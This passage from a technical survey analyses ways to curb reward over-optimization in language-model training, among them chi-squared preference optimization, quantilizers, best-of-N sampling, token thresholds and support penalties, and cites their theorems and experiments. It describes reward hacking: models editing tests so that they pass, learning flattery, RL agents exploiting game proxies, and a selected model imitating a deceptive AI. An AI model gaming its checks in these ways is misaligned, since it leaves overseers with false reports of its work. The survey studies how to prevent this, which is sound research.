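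In one example, the base model gives a decent reply half the time and a useless one most of the rest. It also has two very rare replies, one excellent and one bad, each with probability $1/(2n)$, where $n$ is the number of comparisons. There is about a 13% chance that neither rare reply appears in the data, and the learner may then wrongly conclude that the bad one is best. With 10,000 comparisons and $\beta = 0.01$, DPO gives the bad reply nearly every time, while the modified method gives it at most about 1% of the time. A much larger $\beta$ would prevent this failure in DPO, but would also keep it too close to the base model, which often gives useless replies.

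The main theorem compares the learned policy $\hat\pi$ with any other policy $\pi'$. With probability at least $1 - \delta$, and for a suitable $\beta$, the shortfall in average true reward $J$ satisfies

$$J(\pi') - J(\hat\pi) \lesssim V e^{2R} \sqrt{\frac{C(\pi') \log(|\Pi| / \delta)}{n}}.$$

Here $V$ bounds the differences between implied rewards, $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies the model could represent, and $\lesssim$ hides a constant factor. The learner needs 60 times as many comparisons to compete with a policy whose coverage coefficient is 100 as with one whose coefficient is 1.7. For DPO, the corresponding bound depends on the worst-covered policy the model could represent, even if the learner only needs to compete with a well-covered one.

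This guarantee assumes that the model can represent the ideal policy and that the model's implied rewards stay within bounds. The best $\beta$ depends on $C$, the coverage coefficient of the policy to be matched, and choosing $\beta$ without accounting for $C$ replaces $C$ with $C^2$ in the guarantee. The factor $e^{2R}$ is also about 22,000 for rewards that range from 0 to 5, so the theorem is better for comparing methods than for predicting how much data a real model needs.

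People's choices must also follow the Bradley-Terry model, in which the odds of preferring one reply to another are $e$ raised to the difference in their true rewards. If raters like flattery, flattery counts as true reward here, and no amount of pessimism discourages it. The correlated-proxy theorem allows for biased raters, because its true reward can differ from what they judge. Huang and colleagues also prove that no method can achieve the same kind of guarantee for arbitrary preferences, which may be circular (A beats B, B beats C and C beats A).

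They tested the method on summarizing Reddit posts with a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model. GPT-4o judged how often each summary beat a baseline.

| β | Passes through the data | Chi-squared preference optimization | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

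The first row is the standard setup for DPO, where the difference is within the margin of error. The modified method's advantage appears when training runs too long or the penalty is too weak, which matches the wider range of workable penalty weights in the RLHF experiment. Part of this advantage comes from the modified method being stricter at the same $\beta$, since it adds a chi-squared penalty to the KL penalty.

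Penalty weights are even harder to compare between papers. Huang and colleagues define the chi-squared divergence with an extra factor of 1/2, while Laidlaw and colleagues penalize its square root, so the same weight gives penalties of different strength.

Both language experiments used policies with at most 1.4 billion parameters, but the KL penalty has also been tested on a larger model. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes training Llama-3.1-8B against a 14-billion-parameter judge that scores replies without reasoning first. Reward hacking, as measured by a stronger judge, was similar with no penalty and with KL weights of 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1. A sweep over four weights could have missed a narrow working range like the one in the Pythia experiment, where only two of the nine KL weights beat the base model.

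## Quantile selection

A chi-squared penalty limits an average of probability ratios, so a policy can still make a very rare output far more likely, as long as it stays rare. Quantile selection instead caps each ratio. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the method in a 2016 workshop paper on systems called quantilizers. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarizes her paper.

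A quantilizer ranks the base model's outputs by proxy reward and samples from the best-scoring fraction $q$ in their base proportions. If $M$ is the score at which that fraction ends, then

$$Q(y) = \begin{cases} \pi_{\text{base}}(y)/q & \text{if } r(y) > M, \\ \text{whatever probability remains} & \text{if } r(y) = M, \\ 0 & \text{if } r(y) < M. \end{cases}$$

Suppose $q$ is 25% in the section 2 example of the user with a mistaken belief. The endorsing reply scores highest and fills 1 of the 25 percentage points. Corrections, which make up 60% of the base model's replies, fill the other 24. The quantilizer therefore endorses the mistake in 4% of its replies and corrects it in 96%. Its average proxy reward is 1.04. The KL-penalized policy in section 4 endorsed the mistake 10.9% of the time at the same average. No policy with this average could endorse the mistake less than 4% of the time,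 because only endorsements score above 1.

Quantile selection needs a rule for outputs with equal scores. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, allows any order among them, while *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) divides the probability at the cutoff in proportion to the base distribution. In the bug-fixing example, the base model repairs the program in 20% of attempts and edits the tests in 1%, and both earn full reward. At $q = 1\%$, an unlucky ordering would select only edited tests, while the proportional rule would select them one time in 21.

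### The bound on hidden costs

Outputs above the cutoff become exactly $1/q$ times as frequent, outputs below it disappear, and outputs at the cutoff receive at most $1/q$ times their base probability. For any cost $c(y)$ that is never negative, it follows that

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim Q}[c(y)] = \sum_y Q(y)\,c(y) \le \frac{1}{q} \sum_y \pi_{\text{base}}(y)\,c(y) = \frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{base}}}[c(y)].$$

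Sampling from the top 10% thus causes at most 10 times as much harm, on average, as sampling from the base model, and sampling from the top 1% at most 100 times as much. The proof uses no information about what the harm is, so the bound covers harms that the developers never thought of. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of problems in the theory of agents, describes the approach as appealing because developers can call a class of actions safe without trusting any individual action in it, but adds that it "leaves a lot to be desired".

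Taylor also proved that a quantilizer gets the most expected proxy reward of any policy whose expected cost is at most $1/q$ times the base model's for every non-negative cost function. If a cost falls only on a single output, this requirement means the policy can't produce that output more than $1/q$ times as often as the base model does. Any output could be the costly one, so the requirement amounts to the same cap on every output. Under that cap, a policy gets the most proxy reward by raising the highest-scoring outputs to their limit and working downwards, as a quantilizer does.

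To turn this into a statement about true reward, let the hidden cost of an output be its proxy reward minus its true reward, and let $k$ be the average hidden cost under the base model. If hidden costs are never negative, the quantilizer's average true reward is at least

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim Q}[r(y)] - \frac{k}{q}.$$

Lowering $q$ raises the first term and also the amount subtracted. For example, suppose that 10% of the base model's outputs have a proxy reward of 10, the rest have 0, and $k$ is 0.5. Copying the base model guarantees a true reward of 0.5. Sampling from the top 10% guarantees 5. Sampling from the top 5% guarantees only 0, because the average proxy reward is already at its maximum of 10 and the amount subtracted has doubled. According to the forum post *When to use quantilization*, quantilization gives the best guarantee when a group of fairly common actions does much better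 than average, and otherwise imitation usually does.

### What the guarantee assumes

The bound on true reward fails if the proxy can underestimate outputs as well as overestimate them. Carey shows that if the true reward can exceed the proxy by up to $b$, the guarantee falls by a further $(1-q)b/q$. In the last example, with $q = 10\%$ and $b = 1$, it drops from 5 to −4, because hidden benefits can offset hidden harms in the base model's average. If the 90% of outputs that the quantilizer discards are each 1 unit better than they look, the 10% it keeps can be 14 units worse than they look while the average hidden cost is still 0.5.

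Carey proves that if the true reward can exceed the proxy by any amount but can't fall short by more than a fixed amount, the best guarantee comes from copying the base distribution or maximizing the proxy. If there is no limit in either direction, only copying gives any guarantee. *When to use quantilization* suggests that this case fits general, autonomous tasks, since an AI's actions can bring astronomical benefits or harms and even demonstrated actions have complicated consequences. Writing a reply or a short program better fits the case that favours quantilization, because a proxy rarely misses enormous benefits there.

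The guarantee can hold even if the hidden cost of an action has no upper limit, provided that the average cost under the base model is small. A commenter on *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, a forum post by Jermyn, is therefore not quite right to say that the guarantee disappears without such a limit. But Jermyn's reply still stands. He doubts that anyone can find useful bounds on the cost, and an average that depends on very rare disasters is hard to measure.

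Every method needs some assumption of this kind. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, study agents that see a possibly false reward in each state. In their example, a robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its sensor, which then shows maximum reward. If the reward could be corrupted in any way, the robot can't rule out that the shower reward is genuine and the reward for baking cakes is false. For every true reward function, an opposite one with a matching corruption produces identical observations, and whatever the robot gains under one it loses under the other. Whatever policy the robot follows, its worst-case shortfall from the best policy is therefore at least half that of the worst policy.

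Randomization helps when corruption is rare. Suppose that at most five of 100 states show false rewards, and at least 50 have a true reward of 0.5 or more. A maximizer goes to the state that shows the highest reward, which may well be false. An agent that picks at random among all the states showing at least 0.5 has at most a 5 in 55 chance, or about 9%, of picking one whose true reward is lower than that. Everitt and colleagues conclude that quantilization may be more robust when high-reward states greatly outnumber corrupt ones. The base distribution here is uniform over states, so the protection comes from the rarity of false rewards and doesn't depend on imitating people.

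### Maximizing, satisficing and KL penalties

At $q = 1$, a quantilizer copies the base model. As $q$ shrinks towards zero, it approaches a maximizer that always returns the top-scoring output the base model can produce. In the example with the mistaken user, the policy always endorses the mistake when $q$ is 1% or less.

Satisficing means accepting any action that is good enough. MIRI presents quantilization as a formal version of this idea, but the two differ. A satisficer's rule doesn't specify which acceptable action to take, so a satisficer could meet its target by building a second system that maximizes. A quantilizer would do this at most $1/q$ times as often as the base distribution does, which is still rare if people almost never respond to a task by building a maximizer.

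When the cutoff falls between two outputs, every output a quantilizer produces has a probability ratio of $1/q$, so its KL divergence is $\log(1/q)$ and its chi-squared divergence is $1/q - 1$. (If the cutoff splits an output's probability, both divergences are lower.) Selecting the top 1% gives a KL divergence of 4.6 nats, but a KL limit of 4.6 nats does not cap any single ratio. In section 3, a policy with a divergence of 0.0003 nats made its exploits $10^{13}$ times as frequent. A quantilizer with the same divergence could make them 1.0003 times as frequent.

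A quantilizer also applies the same multiplier to every output above the cutoff, no matter how high it scores. An exploit with a reward of a million is therefore boosted no more than an output that barely passes, whereas under a KL penalty it would take nearly all the probability.

### Quantilizers in three games

Carey tested quantilizers on recordings of people playing simple computer games. A network learned to imitate only the best-scoring fraction $q$ of the recordings, with $q$ as low as 1%. For comparison, Carey trained a second network on all the recordings and an agent by reinforcement learning on the proxy.

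The reinforcement-learning agents exploited the proxy rewards in *Mountain Car*, *Hopper* and *Video Pinball*. In *Mountain Car*, a car in a valley should reach the finish line quickly. The proxy rewarded its distance to the right, and the car stayed on the hill to the right. In *Hopper*, a simulated robot should move forward without falling. The proxy rewarded leaning forward, and the robot leaned over and fell. In *Video Pinball*, the proxy was the game's own score, and the agent trapped the ball between two bumpers, which can increase the score indefinitely.

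The quantilizers earned more true reward than these agents in every game. In *Hopper*, the quantilizer with $q = 1\%$ also did much better than the imitator, but larger fractions made little difference. In the other two games, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than the imitator. The theory would suggest the reverse, because the guarantee applies only in *Video Pinball*.

A shortage of data may explain part of this. The top 1% of the 3,835 *Hopper* recordings is 38 games, while the top 1% of the 380 *Video Pinball* recordings is about four. A network trained on four games will imitate them badly, so the guarantee, which applies only to an exact quantilizer, does not cover it.

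### Best-of-N sampling

Best-of-N sampling, which developers already use, is similar to quantilization. It draws N outputs and returns the highest-scoring one. It can return an output only if it drew that output, and the probability of drawing it is at most N times its base probability. Best-of-N therefore has the same cap on ratios, and the same bound on hidden costs, as a quantilizer with $q = 1/N$.

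The two spread their probability differently. The table compares their ratios at $N = 100$, for a model whose possible outputs each have a tiny probability.

| Output's rank under the base model | Quantilizer, q = 1% | Best-of-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Top 0.1% | 100 | 90.6 |
| Top 0.5% | 100 | 60.9 |
| Top 2% | 0 | 13.5 |
| Top 5% | 0 | 0.6 |

Within the top 1%, best-of-100 is more likely to return the highest-ranked outputs than the others, and in 37% of cases it returns an output from outside the top 1%. Drawing, say, 1,000 outputs and choosing at random among the best ten would approximate the quantilizer more closely.

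In the example with the mistaken user, the methods give similar results for small N and differ more for large N.

| Reply | Base model | q = 1/4 | Best-of-4 | q = 1/100 | Best-of-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrects the mistake | 60% | 96% | 93.7% | 0% | 36.6% |
| Avoids the question | 39% | 0% | 2.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Endorses the mistake | 1% | 4% | 3.9% | 100% | 63.4% |

Researchers have long reported the KL divergence of best-of-N sampling as $\log N - (N-1)/N$, which is 3.6 nats for $N = 100$. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) prove that this is only an upper bound in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. Best-of-N returns the better one with probability $1 - 2^{-N}$, so the divergence never exceeds $\log 2$, or 0.69 nats. The formula gives 5.9 nats at $N = 1000$ and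 keeps growing with $N$.

The formula is nearly exact when the N draws are unlikely to contain the same output twice. If no output has a base probability above $\delta$, the error is at most $2N(N-1)\delta$. The error is usually negligible for replies of several sentences, but it can be large for one-word answers. For such cases, Beirami and colleagues propose an estimator that uses the base probability of the returned output.

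They also prove that best-of-N can beat a fresh output from the base model, as judged by the proxy, at most $N/(N+1)$ of the time. The limit is 80% for $N = 4$, 94% for $N = 16$ and 99% for $N = 100$. Beyond that, more draws hardly improve the win rate, while the cap on hidden harm keeps rising in proportion to N. A larger N mainly makes sense if the very best outputs are much better than the merely good ones.

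A cap on ratios does little against an exploit that is already common. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) demonstrates this by calculating the exact best-of-N distribution over a small set of outputs for every N up to 4,096. One proxy overrates two rare, bad outputs. As regularization weakens, the true reward of a policy trained on this proxy rises from 0.31 to about 0.67, then falls to 0.40. A second proxy makes its largest error on an output that the base model already produces often. Both best-of-N and the trained policy lose true reward as they come to favour that output, without the early gains. Because this top-scoring output has substantial base probability, the KL divergence stays bounded however large N becomes, so it can remain low while true reward falls.

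### Filtering on a pass/fail check

When the proxy is a check that an output either passes or fails, a system can sample from the base model until something passes. The result is the base distribution restricted to passing outputs:

$$p(y) = \frac{\pi_{\text{base}}(y)\, v(y)}{Z}, \qquad Z = \Pr\nolimits_{\pi_{\text{base}}}(v(y) = 1),$$

where $v(y)$ is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. This is a quantilizer with $q = Z$, the base model's pass rate. Each passing output becomes $1/Z$ times as frequent, and the KL divergence is $\log(1/Z)$, the lowest possible for a policy that always passes. As section 2 explained, a KL-penalized policy approaches the same distribution as $\beta$ goes to zero, at least in theory.

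Sampling until an output passes takes $1/Z$ attempts on average, so developers may prefer to train a model to imitate the filtered distribution. Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues did this in *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (2026) for mathematical proofs in Lean, a formal language with an automatic proof checker. They started from DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-SFT, a 7-billion-parameter model, trained it on about 10,000 problems, and held back 200 for testing.

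An imperfect model can't match the filtered distribution exactly, and its errors depend on how training measures the mismatch. Ordinary reinforcement learning with a KL penalty in effect minimizes the divergence of the policy from the target, averaged over the policy's outputs. This penalizes invalid proofs severely but barely penalizes leaving out valid ones. The opposite divergence, averaged over the target's outputs, penalizes omissions more and invalid proofs less. Kruszewski and colleagues use a family of divergences that runs between these two, with a parameter $\alpha$ that shifts the emphasis from covering every valid proof at 0 to avoiding every invalid one at 1.

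They sampled 256 proofs per test problem before and after training. A problem counts as easy if at least 80% of its proofs are correct and as unsolved if none are. GRPO is the standard reinforcement-learning method from section 2.

| Training | Became easy | Went from unsolved to solved | Went from solved to unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered target, α = 0.25 | 26 | 7 | 3 |
| Filtered target, α = 0.999 | 68 | 6 | 16 |
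| GRPO, no KL penalty | 81 | 3 | 24 |
| GRPO, strong KL penalty | 34 | 4 | 3 |

GRPO without a penalty made the most problems easy, but the model could no longer solve 24 problems that the base model could solve with enough attempts. Its success rate on a single attempt was much higher than the base model's, yet the base model overtook it once each had 16 attempts. The model trained with $\alpha = 0.25$ solved a larger share of problems within 256 attempts than any other method compared, and still improved on the base model's single-attempt success. Models trained with $\alpha$ near 1 matched reinforcement learning on single attempts and typically covered more problems.

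On one problem that the researchers examined closely, GRPO produced 16 identical proofs. Exact filtering couldn't do this unless the base model had only one valid proof. The cap of $1/Z$ therefore holds for the filtered distribution, but a model trained to approximate that distribution can exceed the cap on the outputs it produces most often.

Lean's checker is also an unusually good proxy, since a proof that passes is almost certainly valid. With a weaker check, keeping the variety of passing outputs also keeps the exploits, such as the edited tests in the bug-fixing example. Kruszewski and colleagues warn that low values of $\alpha$, which enforce the check less strictly, would be more worrying when the aim is to make a model follow behavioural rules. They tested only one base model on one kind of task.

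### When the base distribution is unsafe

The bound is a multiple of the base distribution's expected cost, so it guarantees little if that cost is high. Taylor had in mind a distribution of actions people might plausibly take. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* includes quantilizers with a uniform base distribution in its analysis of power-seeking. A uniform distribution contains no information about which actions people consider normal.

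Jermyn considers the obvious practical choice, a language model trained on human text and prompted to write as a good person who wants to accomplish the task. The model might instead write as someone who mistakenly believes they are good. Smaller values of $q$ make this worse. To solve a hard problem in biology, the model may first imitate a capable biologist, then one more brilliant than any now alive, and eventually a deceptive AI pretending to be a brilliant biologist. A language model gives some probability to each of these continuations, and the last could score very well.

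Cohen and colleagues' point about imitators, from section 3, also applies to quantilizers. If people never take some action but the imitator gives it a probability of 0.1%, a quantilizer with $q = 1\%$ can take that action 10% of the time.

Testing the base model gives limited assurance that a quantilizer built on it is safe. A harmful output that appears once in a million samples has a 1% chance of showing up in 10,000 tests, yet a quantilizer with $q = 0.01\%$ could produce it in 1% of its answers. To certify a base model for a given $q$, developers need to rule out harms $1/q$ times rarer than the acceptable final rate, which takes at least $1/q$ times as many tests.

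One commenter replied to Jermyn that quantilizers were meant to be safer than other kinds of optimizer when the training distribution is safe and the task needs little filtering, not to make generative models safer. The commenter also thought that unsafe training data was a bigger problem than the statistical trade-off between power and safety. This is a fair defence of the theorem, but it means that most of the safety has to come from something other than quantilization.

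### When the task is hard

If the base model succeeds at a task in a fraction $p$ of its attempts, a quantilizer can succeed at most $p/q$ of the time. To succeed reliably, it therefore needs a $q$ of about $p$ or less. If the base model solves a task once in a million attempts, hidden harm can grow by a factor of a million at this $q$, and the system has to generate about a million outputs for each answer.

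Jermyn makes the same point in terms of information. Selecting the top fraction $q$ provides $\log_2(1/q)$ bits of optimization and requires $1/q$ samples, so ten bits take about 1,000 samples and twenty bits about a million. Jermyn suspects that the computing power would be better used on a larger model with longer training.

A commenter suggested partly solving the computation problem by training a second model on the filtered outputs, so that the sampling-heavy step happens once instead of with every answer. This resembles what Kruszewski and colleagues did, and it has the same weakness, since the second model is not guaranteed to stay within the cap.

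The growth in possible harm is harder to avoid. MIRI mentions a variant, targeted-impact quantilization, that requires low impact only within a restricted domain and might capture more of the benefit of maximizing without a proportional increase in harm. Jermyn could not see where the improvement came from, because the algorithm appeared to be the same. A better base model also helps, because it solves more tasks at a moderate $q$. But if developers improve it through reward training, its outputs are no longer a sample of what people would do, and the original argument for trusting it gets weaker.

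A very small $q$ can also remove the benefit of selection. In the heavy-tailed example of section 3, where 1% of the base model's outputs are excellent and the rest are worthless, a quantilizer with $q$ of about 1.1% gives excellent outputs 93% of the time. At a $q$ of one in a billion, the share falls back to about 1%, no better than the base model, though the cost bound still holds.

Moderate selection is clearly right in this example, but choosing $q$ in practice requires some measurement of true reward, as choosing $\beta$ does. Developers who know that the errors concentrate at the very top of the ranking could also discard the highest scores. Taylor's optimality theorem doesn't justify this, because it assumes that nobody knows where the hidden costs lie.

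### Repeated selection

Selecting the top 10% of outputs, training a model to imitate them, and then selecting the top 10% of the new model's outputs amounts to selecting the top 1% of the original ones. After five rounds, the cap on the ratio is 100,000. This compounds as it does with the reference resets in section 2.

Optimization software already uses this kind of loop. The cross-entropy method repeatedly samples candidate solutions, keeps a percentage with the highest scores, and shifts its sampling distribution toward them. *The Cross-Entropy Method Optimizes for Quantiles* (Goschin, Weinstein and Littman, 2013) shows that when scores are noisy, the method doesn't maximize the average score. Suppose half the candidates always score 1, and the other half score 2 with probability 20% and otherwise 0. The second kind averages only 0.4 but produces all of the top 10% of scores. Taylor's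 quantilizer avoids this error because it ranks actions by expected reward, but a system that ranks each output by one noisy judgment does not.

A commenter on Jermyn's post saw an advantage in repeating the selection. After each round, the model would be trained on its own best outputs, so what it produces when imitating a fairly good biologist would gradually improve. Jermyn granted that a continuous path might avoid a sudden switch to imitating a deceptive AI, but thought it plausible that such a path also leads from an average human to a very dangerous model.

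Developers can instead fix the combined cap in advance. For example, ten rounds that each keep the top 63% have a combined cap of 100. This works only if developers count every round since the last model they had reason to trust, including rounds that earlier developers ran.

The same multiplication happens when an agent quantilizes a series of decisions one at a time. Suppose it picks two numbers between 0 and 1, the base distribution is uniform, and the proxy is their sum. Selecting the top eighth of all pairs makes each permitted pair 8 times as likely, but selecting the top eighth for each number separately restricts both to values above 0.875 and makes those pairs 64 times as likely. Quantilizing each token separately is an extreme case, because a long answer contains hundreds of choices.

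How much this matters depends on the kind of harm. If the total harm is the sum of separate harms from each decision, the expected total is still at most $1/q$ times the base model's, however many decisions there are. The danger is harm that depends on the combination of decisions. For example, suppose an agent buys or sells one share every minute, and the base distribution gives each action a 50% chance. At $q = 50\%$, the agent takes whichever action scores higher, and neither action ever becomes more than twice as likely. Yet after 20 minutes, the agent can be certain to have made a sequence of trades that the base distribution produces about once in a million attempts. If another computer recorded the trades as ones and zeros and ran them as a program, a longer sequence could make it do almost anything.

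## Likelihood thresholds and the poor quality of the most probable text

A quantilizer can return an output that the base model writes once in a billion attempts, provided that it scores well. A likelihood threshold forbids such outputs altogether. Applied to whole outputs, it allows only the set

$$A_\tau(x) = \{\, y : \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x) \ge \tau \,\}.$$

This set contains at most $1/\tau$ outputs, since their probabilities add up to no more than 1. None of them can become more than $1/\tau$ times as frequent, so the KL divergence is at most $\log(1/\tau)$. This limit is weak for long text. A threshold of $10^{-30}$ permits a divergence of up to 69 nats, more than three times the KL budget with which the teacher in section 3 learned to say nothing.

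A single log-probability threshold also can't suit outputs of different lengths. If the base model's ordinary text has a surprise of 2.5 nats per token, a 30-token reply has a log-probability of about −75 and a 300-token reply about −750. A threshold of −100 rejects practically every long reply but accepts ten-token replies with 10 nats per token, which would be close to gibberish. Developers could limit the average surprise per token instead, but then predictable tokens can offset bizarre ones. Under an average limit of 4 nats, a 100-token reply with 80 tokens at 0.5 nats each can have 18 nats in each of the other 20.

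### Token thresholds, top-k and nucleus sampling

A token threshold with a fixed cutoff $\epsilon$ allows a token only if the base model gives it a probability above $\epsilon$, given the preceding text. This works for outputs of any length, and a predictable token can't compensate for a bizarre one. However, it guarantees little about whole outputs. A hundred tokens, each with a probability just above 1%, make an output with a probability of about $10^{-200}$.

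Two popular rules let the cutoff vary with the context. Top-k sampling keeps the $k$ most probable tokens. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019) introduced nucleus sampling, or top-p, which keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least $p$.

An invented example shows how top-k and nucleus sampling differ. After "The capital of France is", one token has a probability of 95%. After "She picked up the", 200 nouns have a probability of 0.4% each, and thousands of other tokens share the remaining 20%. Top-k with $k = 40$ keeps 39 poor alternatives in the first case and excludes 160 good nouns in the second. Nucleus sampling with $p = 80\%$ keeps one token in the first case and all 200 nouns in the second.

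Researchers developed both rules for sampling from a finished model. The software rescales the allowed tokens' probabilities to add up to 1, which under nucleus sampling multiplies each by at most $1/p$. In reward training, the policy sets its own probabilities within the allowed set, so this modest factor no longer limits how much a token's probability can increase.

### The unreliable tail

A likelihood threshold can help because a model's least probable tokens are often wrong. When Holtzman and colleagues sampled from GPT-2 Large, an early OpenAI language model, without any cutoff, the text soon became incoherent. They attribute this to the tail of the distribution, tens of thousands of tokens that are each improbable but together get sampled too often. If 2% of sampled tokens come from the tail, a 100-token text has an 87% chance of containing at least one, and the model then has to continue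 from it.

Finlayson, Koller and colleagues (2023), in *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, prove that a threshold can remove every token that should have had zero probability. Let $p^*_i$ be the true probability of token $i$ in some context and $\hat p_i$ the model's estimate. Suppose that the model never underestimates a token's log-probability by more than $\delta$, so that $\hat p_j \ge e^{-\delta} p^*_j$ for every token $j$. Since the model's probabilities add up to 1, it can't overestimate any token by much either:

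$$\hat p_i = 1 - \sum_{j \ne i} \hat p_j \le 1 - e^{-\delta}(1 - p^*_i) \le p^*_i + 1 - e^{-\delta}.$$

The model therefore assigns a probability of at most $1 - e^{-\delta}$ to a token with zero true probability, and any cutoff at or above that value removes the token.

This condition is hard to meet. If the model gives every token at least 90% of its true probability, the guaranteed cutoff is 10%, which would reject all 200 nouns in the example above. A cutoff of 0.01% is guaranteed only if the model underestimates no token by more than 0.01% of its true probability. Developers also can't measure $\delta$, because nobody knows the true distribution. Finlayson and colleagues acknowledge that it isn't entirely clear what a true distribution of language means, and use the distribution behind internet text as a substitute. The theorem helps to explain why truncation works, but developers can't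 use it to choose a practical cutoff.

A non-zero true probability also only means that someone might write the token. People write flattery and cheat on tests, so the theorem does not protect against exploits of that kind.

Thresholds also can't fix some plain errors, because when the model gives a bad token more probability than a good one, no cutoff can remove only the bad one. Finlayson and colleagues trace some of these mistakes to the model's last layer, which turns a fairly short list of numbers into probabilities for the whole vocabulary and so can't represent every distribution. Their alternative uses this restriction to identify tokens that might have zero true probability, whatever their rank. In pilot tests on open-ended text, it did better than threshold methods when all the methods kept close to the most probable tokens.

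### Masks during reward training

The most direct way to impose a token threshold is an action mask, which sets the probability of every forbidden token to zero before the policy chooses. A mask can also enforce a threshold $\tau$ on whole outputs by forbidding any token that would take the running product of probabilities below $\tau$. This works because each new token can only lower the product. Once the product is close to $\tau$, though, the policy might have no permitted way to finish its sentence.

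*Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing* (Ramamurthy, Sifa and colleagues, 2022) introduces a training method called NLPO (natural language policy optimization). NLPO applies nucleus sampling to a copy of the policy and masks every token outside the nucleus. It updates the copy periodically, so the mask reflects which tokens were probable under a recent version of the policy, whereas a threshold based on the base model would stay fixed.

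In one task, GPT-2 had to continue film reviews as positively as possible, and a sentiment classifier supplied the reward. The researchers also measured how natural the text was by its perplexity, which is $e$ raised to the average surprise per token. Higher perplexity counted as less natural.

| Training | Sentiment score | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.489 | 32.2 |
| KL penalty | 0.602 | 33.8 |
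| KL penalty and mask, p = 0.9 | 0.611 | 33.8 |
| KL penalty and mask, p = 0.5 | 0.588 | 32.4 |
| No KL penalty, no mask | 0.838 | 41.9 |
| Mask without KL penalty | 0.858 | 41.4 |

The mask made little difference in either setting. Ramamurthy and colleagues conclude that models exploit the reward without the KL penalty, and the last row shows that the mask did not prevent this. One likely reason is that the mask was updated along with the policy. Once training makes a token probable enough, it enters the nucleus at the next update, so the policy can move far in small steps, as it can with the moving reference in section 2. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about a mask fixed to the base model.

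In a Stanford student project, *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, Qian, Xu and Dupenloup compared several masks on a similar task, again taking them from the policy under training. A fixed cutoff of $10^{-7}$ raised the sentiment score from 0.919 to 0.993 and the perplexity from 47 to 97. GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens, so this cutoff can remove at most 0.5% of the probability at any step, and the mask alone can hardly account for text that different. After training with another mask, whose cutoff depended on entropy, the policy continued "I used to watch" with a string of great-grandmothers and great-aunts. The classifier may well have rewarded the word "great". The training runs were short and the model was tiny, but the sample shows a repetitive exploit getting past a token threshold.

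### Penalties for unsupported tokens

In *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025) apply the threshold to a different distribution. They want to identify the tokens that are familiar to the reward model, because its errors cause over-optimization. Their reward model has a second output that predicts the next token in the answers it was trained on, and a token counts as supported if its predicted probability exceeds $10^{-4}$.

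Instead of banning unsupported tokens, the method changes their estimated value. In reinforcement learning, a value estimate predicts the future reward from choosing token $a$ after text $s$. The modified estimate is

$$Q(s, a) = \begin{cases} \text{the usual estimate} & \text{if } \pi_{\text{data}}(a \mid s) > \epsilon, \\ Q_{\min} & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

where $\pi_{\text{data}}$ is the predicted distribution and $Q_{\min}$ is lower than any value a real reply could have. The policy learns to avoid a token that leads to the worst possible result. Once it uses only supported tokens, their estimated values are the same as without the rule. Dai and colleagues prove that an idealized version of the method keeps improving until it reaches the best policy that uses only supported tokens. A KL penalty, in contrast, charges for every departure from the base model, including departures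 that the reward model can judge well.

To check that support matters, they paired each reply that a policy wrote during ordinary reward training with a reply from the initial model. They counted a reply as unsupported if it contained even one unsupported token. The proxy agreed with a larger "gold" reward model on the order of 75.9% of the pairs with supported replies and 58.1% of those with unsupported ones, where guessing would give 50%. Two repeat runs gave gaps of 9 and 16 percentage points, so this simple test helps identify where the proxy fails.

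The main experiments trained Alpaca-7B against three proxies with 0.8 to 2.7 billion parameters. Under the new method, the gold score kept rising with all three, while under most of the alternatives it peaked and then declined. Unsupported tokens became much more common as those other policies over-optimized. The new method also avoided over-optimization at larger KL divergences than a KL penalty did, which supports the idea that distance from the base model is only a rough indicator of where the proxy's scores are reliable.

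In another test, Dai and colleagues trained a reward model on an existing preference dataset and used GPT-4o instead of human judges. The table gives the share of comparisons with the initial model that each policy won.

| Method | After 79 steps | After 158 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 50.8% | 46.8% |
| Lowest score from several reward models | 53.2% | 51.8% |
| Penalty for unsupported tokens | 57.5% | 61.5% |

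This comparison left out the KL penalty. Cutoffs from $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-4}$ all worked in the synthetic setting, while $10^{-3}$ and $10^{-7}$ slowed improvement, perhaps because the higher cutoff rejected good tokens and the lower one let in unfamiliar ones. A working range that spans a factor of 100 makes it easier for developers to choose a cutoff. But the method assumes that the reward model is right about familiar text. If raters liked flattery, the training answers contain flattering phrases, and the threshold lets them through.

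### Empty translations and endless loops

Improbable text is often bad, and translation software long relied on the related idea that the most probable text is the best. It uses beam search, which extends several partial texts at once and keeps the most probable ones at each step.

Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, tested what translation software would produce if its search always found the most probable translation. Adding a token always lowers a text's probability, so an exact search can discard any partial translation that is already less probable than the most probable complete one found so far. They used exact search to translate 2,169 English sentences into German. For 51.8% of them, the model's most probable translation was empty. The BLEU score, which measures overlap with a human translation, fell from 30.3 with beam search to 2.1 with exact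 search. With a stronger model, the most probable translation was still empty for 25.8% of sentences.

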